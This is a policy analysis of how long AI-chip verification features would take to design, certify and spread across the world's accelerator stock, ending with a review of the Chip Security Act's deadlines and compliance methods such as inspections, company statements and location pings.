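OpenTitan publishes the dates of its main milestones, which is rare for a security chip.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Main reason for the time |
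|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to frozen RTL | November 2019 – June 2023 | 43 months | Design and verification |
| Frozen RTL to tapeout | June – November 2023 | 5 months | Layout and sign-off |
| Tapeout to validated chips | November 2023 – February 2024 | 3 months | Manufacture and first tests |
| Validated chips to production | February 2024 – February 2025 | 12 months | Probably a mix of testing, changes and business decisions |
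| Production to first product | February 2025 – March 2026 | 13 months | Probably mostly product schedules |

The whole OpenTitan process took six years and four months, including more than two years after the project had working chips. Google offered production chips for laboratory tests in February 2025 and larger volumes from that spring (*Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, 2025). The first Chromebooks with the chip shipped about a year later, and in March 2026 Google expected to put it in its data centers later that year. Since production chips were already available, slow manufacturing cannot explain the final year, though security tests may have taken up some of it.

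OpenTitan is more useful for estimating the time from a working chip to a product that customers can buy than for estimating design time. Its partners were building an entire chip and inventing a way to develop one in the open, so their design time is a poor guide to how long a simple meter would take.

Caliptra reached a stable design faster. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it at the Open Compute Project's 2022 meeting, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, and Nvidia joined later. Version 1.0 was out by late 2024. But Caliptra is only one block of a chip, so it can't ship until the host chip does. The server security firm Axiado offers it as an option in one of its products. ABI Research expected adoption to speed up in 2026, but noted that vendors such as Nvidia and AMD had not yet announced specific product lines that use it. Microsoft describes adoption as broad. Both could be right,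 since companies may add the block to a design years before they announce the chip.

### The queue for FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data or signs messages. Federal agencies generally need validated modules to protect sensitive data. Companies can sell to other customers while they wait for validation, so the wait would delay a verification feature only if a law or a buyer required validation.

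An accredited laboratory tests the module first. The government's validation program then reviews the laboratory's report and sends back comments. Lawlor (2025), speaking for a testing firm, estimated that the program had about 15 staff for 236 modules, and said that its resources were shrinking as the program grew.

The public tracker sec-certs records how long modules spend at each stage of the government's part of the process. The table uses the tracker's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards, and its logs for an Intel module and two versions of a module for the Go programming language.

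| Module | Joined the list | Days waiting | Days in review | Days on comments | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro security engine | May 2025 | 329 | 25 | 23 | 377 |
| Intel network module | June 2025 | 250 | 50 | 41 | 341 |
| Go module, first version | May 2025 | 200 | 116 | 28 | 344 |
| Go module, second version | April 2026 | 80 | 29 | 89 | 205 |

The last total includes a week for payment and resubmission. The Amazon module waited for 87 percent of its time on the list.

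The queue then shrank quickly. In late June 2026, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) showed 295 modules in process. On November 30, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181. Of the 172 that NIST named, 69 were in review, and 65 were back with laboratories that had to answer comments or resubmit. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, probably for some reason other than the length of the queue.

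A module submitted in December 2026 might therefore wait only a month or two for its review, but the whole government stage still takes about half a year or more. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected a module submitted on May 19 to receive its certificate by the end of the year. The module was still in the comment stage at the end of November, 195 days after submission.

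Waiting for another validation can delay a module's submission. Geomys, which maintains the Go module, reported in 2025 that it could not submit the module until a source of random numbers had been validated, which took up to three months.

A government can shorten a queue without cutting tests. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* describes how the program began allowing provisional certificates in February 2024 for modules submitted before 2024, when only 19 modules had completed the new process. Lawlor judged that this did little to shorten the wait, so extra reviewers might be more useful.

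A certificate also covers less than people might expect. NIST's *Certificate #5247*, for the first Go module, lists physical security as not applicable, which is normal for software. Even a certificate for well-protected hardware would not show that a meter counts correctly.

### What a rushed review puts at risk

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a mandatory location feature could expose chips in American government systems and critical infrastructure, because the same products are sold everywhere. This is a serious objection to any feature that can turn a chip off. It is a weaker objection to a feature that only signs replies, because an attacker who took over the feature would gain much less, as long as it could not sign anything else.

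The Center's main precedent is the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. In 1994, a paper by Matt Blaze of AT&T revealed a design flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center misdescribes this flaw as a way for unauthorized people to get in through the backdoor. A verification feature could have a flaw like the one Blaze found, letting dishonest owners avoid it while honest owners carry its burden.

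A flaw in how a chip generates keys can go unnoticed for years, even in a certified product. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon security chips had been producing weak keys since at least 2012, although the chips had passed both FIPS and European certification. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which Estonia could update because they also supported another type of key. An accelerator whose only identity key is set in fuses can't be updated this way. Signature methods can also become outdated. Google's first OpenTitan chip can check one kind of quantum-resistant signature at startup, but support for the lattice-based kind has to wait for a second chip.

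A fault in the feature could lead to false accusations of smuggling. In the aging example, 5,000 of a million accelerators stopped responding because of the fault. If smugglers have diverted another 1,000 and these are also unresponsive, five out of six unresponsive chips belong to honest owners. A regulator who treated a lack of response as proof of smuggling would usually be wrong. In a treaty between rivals, a few such mistakes could do more damage than having no location checks.

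### Do reuse, proof and updates make speed safe?

Supporters of a quick release can reply that engineers no longer have to start from nothing. They can reuse a small block that others have already tested, prove its most important properties, review it with AI and fix remaining bugs in firmware. All of these steps help, but some help much more than others.

Reusing a security design lets competitors share the work of reviewing it. Nvidia's security researchers found an encryption flaw in Caliptra, a shared security block, and every company that uses the block benefits from the correction. Engineers are also adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra. But a flaw in a shared block can affect every chip that includes it. For Caliptra that could be many chips, because SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra-based security in nearly all the processors, network chips and storage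 controllers they buy.

Formal proof works best on a block that small. It might have caught the ROM flaw if engineers had tried to prove that the chip loads only firmware it has checked, and had allowed for another processor changing memory at any moment. If they had assumed that memory stays the same between the check and the load, the proof would have succeeded despite the flaw.

There is less public evidence for AI-assisted review of chip designs. Caspia Technologies (2026) announced that it was expanding its AI agents for security verification and released some results for Caliptra, but the company sells the product. The approach is still promising because the code is short and public and many flaws follow familiar patterns. AI can probably do much of a two-month code review in days, but it cannot speed up a 1,000-hour stress test. Owners who want to cheat can use similar tools, so skipping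 the review is riskier than it used to be.

Updatable firmware is the most convincing part of the reply. According to Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), a separate flaw in Caliptra's firmware was given its number in the register on April 8, 2026, and was public by June 23, with corrected versions available. The fix was therefore available within 11 weeks of registration and needed no new silicon. Designers should therefore keep the ROM as short as possible and review it most carefully. However, whoever controls the updates could later add a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

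Together, these measures make it fairly reasonable to release firmware quickly. They help much less with new sensors, key storage or ROM, where a mistake stays in the chip.

### A minimum review for an emergency release

The table gives a minimum review, with rough time estimates, for a firmware update that adds location checks to existing accelerators. It assumes that a government urgently needs the checks and the manufacturer cooperates.

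| Work | Time | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts read the new code and all code that uses the signing key | 6–8 weeks | Flaws in the rest of the chip |
| Engineers prove that the new command can sign only location replies and cannot reveal the key | 4–8 weeks | Physical attacks and mistaken assumptions |
| Operators try the update on 3,000 accelerators at known sites | 4–6 weeks | Rare faults and aging |
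| A laboratory attacks sample boards with inexpensive equipment | 6–8 weeks | Attacks that need expensive equipment or many months |
| The manufacturer rehearses withdrawing a bad update and canceling a stolen key | 1–2 weeks | A theft that nobody notices |

Separate teams could do all this in about two months. Corrections and repeated tests would take another month, bringing the total to about three, which is within the two to four months normally spent testing a firmware release. The emergency version would save time mainly by running the reviews in parallel and accepting that they would leave some things unchecked.

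The trial with 3,000 accelerators should be large enough to reveal common false alarms. If none occurs, the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of a million could still have almost 1,000 false alarms, so regulators should at first use a failed check only as a reason to inspect, and the first release shouldn't be able to shut anything down.

Before volume production, new hardware would also need at least the 1,000-hour stress test and a laboratory attack on the actual chip. A rival state could not learn from either test whether the chip hides a backdoor. A feature released this way might be good enough for export controls, where the government and the chipmaker already work together, but a treaty partner would have good reason to ask for the full inspection.

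## How long until most computing power carries the feature

When a new verification feature first goes on sale, almost every accelerator in service lacks it. Nvidia said that its Rubin systems were shipping in June 2026, but it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Firmware updates and retrofits avoid much of this delay, but a feature built into new chips spreads only as fast as buyers install those chips.

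Coverage, the share of computing power that carries the feature, rises faster than the share of chips that carry it, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Blackwell GPUs made up 43 percent of those chips but about 65 percent of their computing power, because each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Computing power is the better measure of what an owner could train, but the number of chips matters for inspectors, who have to find and check individual chips.

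### A simple model

Let *S* be the world's stock of AI computing power on the day the first chips with the feature go on sale. If the stock doubles every *D* months, it will have grown to *S* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Suppose that every added chip carries the feature and that no old chip leaves service. The amount without the feature is then still *S*, and the uncovered share is

*S* ÷ (*S* × 2^(*t*/*D*)) = 2^(−*t*/*D*)

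The size of the stock cancels out, so coverage depends only on how fast the stock grows. With *D* = 10, coverage reaches 50 percent after 10 months, 90 percent after 33 and 95 percent after 43. The uncovered share halves every 10 months, so going from 90 to 95 percent takes as long as going from zero to 50.

The 10-month figure comes from early 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's data center chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. Newer estimates include other chip designers but measure the computing power sold each quarter. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sales had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Much of the difference comes from leaving out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold.

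If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock was still growing a little faster than sales in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI. If sales rose 2.5 times in 2026, the stock would grow about 2.7 times that year. Nine months is therefore a reasonable current value for *D*, though perhaps slightly too long.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | 50% coverage | 90% | 95% | 99% |
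|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (January 2026 estimate) | 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| 2.5 times (October 2026 estimate) | 9 months | 9 months | 30 months | 39 months | 60 months |
| 2.3 times (early 2025 estimate) | 10 months | 10 months | 33 months | 43 months | 66 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 40 months | 52 months | 80 months |
| 1.6 times | 18 months | 18 months | 60 months | 78 months | 120 months |

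The slower rows may be the relevant ones for a chip that ships in 2030. Petrie and Aarne are unsure whether exponential growth can continue after that year, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. If sales stopped growing, the stock would grow by the same amount each year. If the stock had been doubling every nine months until then, coverage would still reach 50 percent in 13 months, but 90 percent would take almost ten years unless old chips left service first.

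### A check against Nvidia's past generations

Nvidia's A100, the first chip of its Ampere generation, began shipping in June 2020. Suppose it had introduced a verification feature and every later generation had kept it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show what share of Nvidia's computing power would have had the feature, alongside the model's figures for *D* = 10.

| Second quarter of | Ampere or newer | Model |
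|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4% | 0% |
| 2021 | 49% | 56% |
| 2022 | 79% | 81% |
| 2023 | 91% | 92% |
| 2024 | 97% | 96% |

This match is surprisingly close for such a crude model, partly because the model's 10-month doubling time comes from the same data. The data are also rough. Epoch AI inferred the mix of generations from a list of clusters that covers only about 20 percent of Nvidia's sales, and it left out Google's chips. Still, the comparison suggests that coverage can realistically reach 90 percent in about three years when growth is this fast and every new generation has the feature.

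### Slow ramps, retirements and old designs

A new chip generation takes several quarters to replace the previous one in sales. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that Blackwell made up 41 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, then 77, 87 and 95 percent in the next three quarters. If computing power doubles every nine months, a ramp like that delays the dates when 90 and 95 percent of it carries the feature by about three and a half months. Chips also need time after the sale to reach a data center and start work, and Epoch AI allows three months for this.

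A much bigger delay would come from companies that add the feature late or never. In the third quarter of 2025, Blackwell accounted for only 58 percent of the computing power sold by all the designers in Epoch AI's data, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei were selling chips too. If a constant share *f* of additions carries the feature, coverage after *t* months is

*f* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*))

and it can never exceed *f*. With Nvidia alone taking part, coverage would level off at about 60 percent. If the other companies joined two years after Nvidia, it would reach 90 percent after about 45 months instead of 30. Even a few holdouts matter: if 5 percent of additions never carried the feature, 90 percent coverage would take 38 months, and coverage would never quite reach 95 percent.

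CNAS points out that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so few governments would have to agree on a requirement. This helps with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but not with those from Huawei, which accounted for about 3 percent of the computing power sold in that quarter.

*Retirements*, by contrast, shorten the wait. Nobody knows how long accelerators last in service. Epoch AI found estimates from three years to more than nine, and assumes an average of five years with a standard deviation of a year and a half. On that assumption, retirements bring the 90 percent date forward by two or three months and the 95 percent date by about four. The effect is small because most of the stock is young at any time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even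 if chips lasted forever.

Retirements matter much more if growth slows. With an 18-month doubling time, they would cut the wait for 90 percent coverage from 60 months to about 45. If sales stopped growing, they would cut it from almost ten years to about four and a half. But owners may sell the accelerators they retire to other data centers, so regulators should count a chip as gone only if they know what happened to it.

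Manufacturers also keep selling old designs. Nvidia still sold Hopper chips in late 2025, three years after the first shipments, and its H100 and H200 sales rose again in one quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.4 million H100s and H200s between October 2024 and October 2025, while Blackwell was replacing them. It also expected H200 sales to China in 2026.

When factories are full, making a chip of an old design adds a chip without the feature and may also take capacity from a new one. The Institute for Progress notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. Each H200 (a Hopper chip) that Nvidia makes may therefore prevent it from making a newer chip. A requirement that applied only to new designs would still allow production of old ones, and could even encourage it if buyers preferred chips without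 the feature.

Suppose the feature ships in every company's new chips at once, sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, and the ramp, installation delay and retirements follow the patterns above. Coverage would then reach 90 percent about 34 months after first shipment. If the first chips ship in August 2028, as in the middle case of the earlier tapeout example, coverage would reach 90 percent in June 2031. If the feature is a meter that requires a new architecture in mid-2030, coverage would reach 90 percent in the spring of 2033, more than six years after a request in December 2026.

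### Comparing the published estimates

Published estimates for built-in features look further apart than they are, because they start and stop at different points.

| Estimate | Starts when | Ends when | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Leading chip firms begin serious work | Chips have adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years | Judgment |
| Deployment time that Ansari attributes to the CNAS report's authors | Development ends | Deployment is "sufficiently widespread" | A further 4 years | Probably judgment |
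| Petrie and Aarne, design | The manufacturer begins active work | All leading designs include the change | 1 to 4 years | Rough guess |
| Petrie and Aarne, replacement | A new generation launches | The old generation is no longer useful at the frontier | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Sales data and judgment |
| Scher and Thiergart, trusted execution environments | November 2024 | The technology is ready for verification | 1 to 4 years | Judgment |

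Petrie and Aarne's replacement time, which they took from Epoch AI's data, has the best evidence behind it. In the model with *D* = 10, it corresponds to coverage of 89 to 96 percent. How small the uncovered share needs to be is a matter of judgment. The further four years in Ansari's paper would mean about 96 percent coverage at the same growth rate, so the two replacement estimates agree fairly well.

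Adding that deployment time to CNAS's range gives 5.5 to 8 years, while Petrie and Aarne's total is 3.7 to 7.9. The upper ends are similar, but Onni Aarne is an author of both works, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide. The lower ends differ mainly because Petrie and Aarne's shortest replacement time is 2.7 years instead of four. Their minimum also allows only one year for the design change, which looks too short for new circuits because manufacturing and testing take about a year after tapeout. Allowing two years would raise their minimum to 4.7 years.

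The estimates also assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart's range depends on whether existing protected computing can withstand attacks by a state. Petrie and Aarne want at least tamper evidence. CNAS considers opposition from mild to open, and estimates in its summary that development and deployment together would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

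Some later accounts attribute to CNAS a longer range of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips, but CNAS's summary doesn't include it. The summary gives 18 months to four years for securing the hardware, and lists tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing as the hardest parts. The longer range might refer to a stricter standard, such as protection against a state that openly attacks its own chips, but the discrepancy is unresolved. Four to eight years is the safer planning assumption for protection against such a state, because nobody has publicly shown a tamper-proof enclosure around a chip as hot as a modern accelerator. Adding 34 months for replacement would bring the total to roughly 7 to 11 years.

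All these totals start when chip firms begin work, so they leave out the time governments need to agree on what they want. A chipmaker that begins just after an architecture freeze could also lose up to two years waiting for the next one. The replacement estimates depend on continued growth, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

### The old chips that remain

High coverage can be misleading because new chips lower the old chips' share of the total, but only retirements reduce the number of old chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. If every accelerator sold from January 2026 onward had carried a meter, coverage would reach 95 percent around April 2029 in the simple model. Even if a third of the old chips had retired by then, about 10 million H100-equivalents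 would have no meter.

A violation needs far fewer. Each of the 16,000 H100s used for Llama 3 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30 percent of that speed, they would together reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 24 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

An owner of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. The world's largest AI data center was that size in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but 100,000 H100s is less than 1 percent of the early 2026 stock. By April 2029 the stock would be about 300 million H100-equivalents, and more than 99.96 percent of it would have to carry the feature to leave fewer than 100,000 without it.

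How much this matters depends on the rule the feature is supposed to verify. Petrie and Aarne stop counting old chips once they are no longer useful for frontier development. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent anyone from secretly keeping up with the leading companies. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, so someone with 100,000 old H100s would soon be far behind.

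It makes much less sense for a fixed limit, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A violator can break that limit with old chips for as long as they work. If the limit also holds back the leading companies, they stop pulling ahead, and a hidden cluster of old chips remains a serious competitor. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing power. Both would make old chips more useful to a violator, because better algorithms get more out of each operation and distributed training would let the owner spread the chips over several smaller sites. A treaty that restricted chip production would make the problem worse by slowing the growth that raises coverage.

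Large clusters of old chips are at least hard to hide. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center uses about twice as much power as its chips, which would bring the total to about 140 megawatts. Inspectors could look for that demand in electricity records or, as Ansari suggests, look for the heat in infrared images. But they would need further evidence to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Smaller clusters would also be harder to spot, since a data center with 16,000 H100s would need only about 22 megawatts.

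Global coverage also doesn't show who owns the chips that lack the feature. About 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world could therefore reach 90 percent coverage while almost none of China's chips had the feature. For a treaty between the United States and China, coverage in each country would be more useful than global coverage.

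Smuggled chips are harder still, because regulators may not know where they are. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At the server price of about $310,000 used earlier, $3 billion would buy nearly 80,000 accelerators, several times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

Governments can reduce the number of chips without the feature by requiring firmware updates, which could reach cooperative owners in about a year, or by retrofitting the largest clusters. They could also buy old chips and destroy them. All three options require a list of who owns which chips. CNAS also considers ownership tracking necessary for features built into new chips.

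CNAS also notes that governments could require the features well before they need to use them. This would be valuable even before governments agree on a treaty. While the stock of computing power doubles every nine months, each month of delay in first shipment adds about 8 percent to the stock of chips without the features, which will later have to be found, retrofitted or watched.

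## Legal deadlines for location verification

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make the US Department of Commerce require security checks on AI chips sold abroad, mainly to catch smuggling into China. The bill Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to do so. Later versions allow a year and accept much simpler checks, including some that need no change to the chip. The simpler checks probably do more than the extra time to make the deadline achievable.

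### The bill's route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the act. It also reported significant opposition from the tech industry. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

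The two chambers then had to agree on one text. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that Bloomberg expected the package to come out within days.

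As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was still in the defense bill after negotiations, but it was not yet law. Passage looks likely, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which resembles the amendment that Huizenga offered in June, but the negotiators may have changed its deadlines.

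### What changed between versions

*Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the May 2025 bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a replacement text dated July 15, 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the committee passed in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), written for the defense bill and dated June 28, gives the most detailed schedule.

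| Version | Requirement due after enactment | What the check must establish | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | The chip's location | No specific methods |
| July 2025 draft | One year | The chip's location | Inspections, company certifications, pings, other methods |
| March 2026 committee version | One year | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | About four options, including inspections and pings |
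| June 2026 amendment | One year | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Inspections, company statements, pings, other methods |

The first version required chips to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism, which suggests something in or on the chip. The July 2025 draft changed the wording to "secured by", which can include a visit from an inspector.

All four versions limit Commerce to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. That alone makes it hard to require new chip hardware in the first stage. The July draft added that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate hardware-based location checks. The June amendment's exclusion is narrower. It covers only location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so a check that uses a signing key already inside the chip would be acceptable.

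Both versions also make clear that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder how a chip works. This exclusion would probably cover offline licensing, which stops a chip when its allowance runs out.

The May 2025 bill defined the chips it covered by export control classification: 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and two related classes. It wasn't limited to data center chips, so it might have covered the most powerful gaming cards. The July draft let the Commerce Department narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centers. The June amendment requires a similar limit and excludes general-purpose processors and network switch chips.

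In every version, the requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already running in a Malaysian data center would be exempt until it moved or changed hands. The June amendment also exempts chips in the United States. Even with perfect compliance, most of the world's AI computing power would therefore not have to be checked for years.

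But Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the information.

### Inspections, company statements and pings

Inspections can start as soon as Commerce has staff, a list of chips and permission to enter. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators abroad and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who picks 60 at random from the export list has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing:

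1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The company could respond by showing inspectors dummies with copied serial numbers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Inspectors could expose the dummies by having each accelerator sign a random number with its existing key, which might need no new firmware on an H100. If the company knew the inspection date, it could also bring the real accelerators back for the day. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. This seems right, and Commerce could require such inspections in the rule without waiting for Congress.

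*Company statements* are even quicker. The June amendment calls them attestations, although they come from a company rather than a chip. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary would periodically confirm that it can account for all its chips. Commerce would have to be satisfied that the company keeps secure control of the chips, operates them, and supervises their repair and disposal. A large cloud company that already tracks its inventory could probably do this within weeks.

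The government would learn fairly little from such a statement, because it would still be relying on the company's own records. A dishonest employee who diverts accelerators might also be able to edit the inventory. The June amendment extends the option to any other organization that Commerce considers reliable. But as worded, the conditions about secure control apply only to American companies and their subsidiaries. That looks like a drafting mistake, and it could become a serious gap if Commerce accepted statements from small foreign data center operators.

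Servers can repeat pings every day, and pings give better evidence unless an attacker has copied the chip's key. None of the three methods shows who is using an accelerator over the internet. According to Faisal, another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.

The change from location to diversion affects how accurate a ping must be. A regulator no longer needs to know which city a chip is in if the result rules out every "destination of concern". These include all countries under a US arms embargo, so the check may have to exclude more than China. Embargoed Myanmar, for example, has a border less than 200 kilometers from Bangkok. If a server in Bangkok measured a two-millisecond round trip to a local chip, the chip could be up to 200 kilometers away at fiber speed, so the result would not quite rule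 out Myanmar. Inspecting that chip might be simpler than trying to shorten the reply time.

The three methods would also satisfy different people. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said that every chip leaving the United States should have a tag showing which country it goes to, but under the June amendment a company could comply without one.

### Time to write the rule and time to build the feature

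Under the Act, chipmakers would have nothing to comply with until Commerce issued a rule. If Commerce issued the rule late, the requirement would also take effect late, even if engineers had finished their work.

The table shows the latest dates under the first and most recent versions, assuming that the Act becomes law on January 1, 2027.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
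| Commerce reports which methods it plans to propose | Not required | July 30, 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | Not required | September 28, 2027 |
| Commerce requires checks on exports | June 30, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Commerce assesses further mechanisms | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Latest date for requiring further mechanisms | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031, if Commerce chooses to |

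Under the June amendment, a chipmaker would have 155 days to prepare if it waited for the July report, and 95 days if it waited for the proposed rules. The final rule could come out on the day the requirement starts.

For new exports, the manufacturer can load and lock firmware before sale, so the schedule needs little time for operators to install an update. Writing, testing, approval and packaging take roughly four to eight months by the estimates given earlier. A chipmaker that starts on January 1 can easily finish within the year. One that waits for the July report has about five months, which is enough only if the project goes quickly. That is less than the 180 days in the original bill, although Commerce would have had to write its rule during those 180 days.

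The schedule is longer largely because of the public consultation. Export control rules are normally exempt from the duty to publish a draft and collect comments, which is partly why the October 2022 chip rule could appear with so little warning. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to propose rules and seek comments on who must comply and how companies should share information. Commerce would also have to explain how the rules work in countries that restrict the export of data. If it took comments for 60 days, it would have five weeks to revise the rule.

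If Commerce published a technical specification early, engineers could write and test the code for signed replies while officials were still deciding which countries needed it.

### Which routes fit the deadlines

The table compares the four technical routes with the two methods that don't change the chip. The timing judgments assume that the chipmaker cooperates from the day the law is enacted and that Commerce quickly decides what it wants.

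| Way to comply | Within 180 days | Within one year | What a regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Yes | Yes | The company vouches for its chips |
| Inspection | At some sites | Yes, with enough inspectors | The chips were present that day |
| Firmware update | Possible for new exports | Likely for new exports | A chip's key answered from within a certain distance |
| Retrofit | Seals and cameras at a few sites | Power sensors or new modules in small numbers | Whether someone opened a housing or changed how a server operates |
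| New logic | No | No | Nothing until 2028 at the earliest, and more likely about 2030 |
| New packaging, sensors or process steps | No | No | Nothing until 2030 at the earliest |

A one-year deadline is too short for new circuits, because wafer processing, packaging and testing alone take about a year after tapeout. It is reasonable for firmware, because the key, the security processor and the network connection already exist. Inspections and company statements can be introduced even sooner, but they depend much more on people being honest or on inspectors arriving unannounced.

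A company statement is enough for a cooperative owner. Pings and surprise inspections would also catch many owners who cheat secretly. None of these methods would do much against a government that openly keeps smuggled chips.

The June amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could accept statements from large cloud companies in low-risk countries and require pings where smuggling is more common. That would be a sensible use of the year, as long as middlemen could not choose the weakest method.

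Commerce could also waive any requirement if it decides that the checks place an undue burden on American competitiveness and that other export control powers have not solved the problem. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing the waiver. The May 2025 bill had no such waiver.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for US chip companies, has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The strength of this objection depends heavily on which version of the bill the association meant.

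The May 2025 version called for location verification on every exported chip within 180 days. IAPS's optimistic estimate was that a systematic rollout of pings could take as little as six months, which would use the whole period and leave Commerce no time to write the rule first. No large trial had tested location verification against owners who were trying to cheat, either. It was therefore fair to call the requirement "untested" and at least defensible to call it "potentially infeasible."

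The objection is much weaker against the June 2026 amendment. Inspections and inventories are ordinary tools of export control. Engineers have demonstrated basic pings on H100s with existing keys, and Nvidia has built location software for its own customers. Pings would still be new at this scale, but the amendment doesn't require Commerce to use them.

Nvidia seems to have been less concerned in private than the trade group was in public. According to a Newsroom America summary, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. This account needs some caution because Foster supports the bill and the conversation was private. It is consistent with what Nvidia has built, but it doesn't cover how long the work would take or how well the result would resist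 an attack.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Faisal reported. The software, which can track processors for US government audits, had been optional a year earlier. The new policy doesn't cover other kinds of customers, but it makes the claim that chipmakers can't track exported accelerators within a year very hard to defend.

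Nvidia has warned investors that tracking could introduce vulnerabilities, a concern that applies even if tracking is feasible. The risk is a reason to review the code that uses the signing key, but extra months help only if the chipmaker uses them for that review.

### The case for shorter deadlines

Other critics think the deadlines are too long. Rehman points out that the May 2025 version had shorter ones and assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, extended them. Some of the deadlines are further away than the point at which Rehman expects AI to become extremely powerful. Rehman has no legal training and offers no direct evidence about the lobbying. But the dates in the bill are upper limits, as Rehman notes, so Commerce could act much sooner.

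The cost of waiting is substantial. If exported computing power doubles every nine months, as the worldwide stock has been doing, the six extra months increase the amount already abroad by about 60 percent:

2^(6.1/9) ≈ 1.6

Those accelerators would be exempt unless they moved or changed hands.

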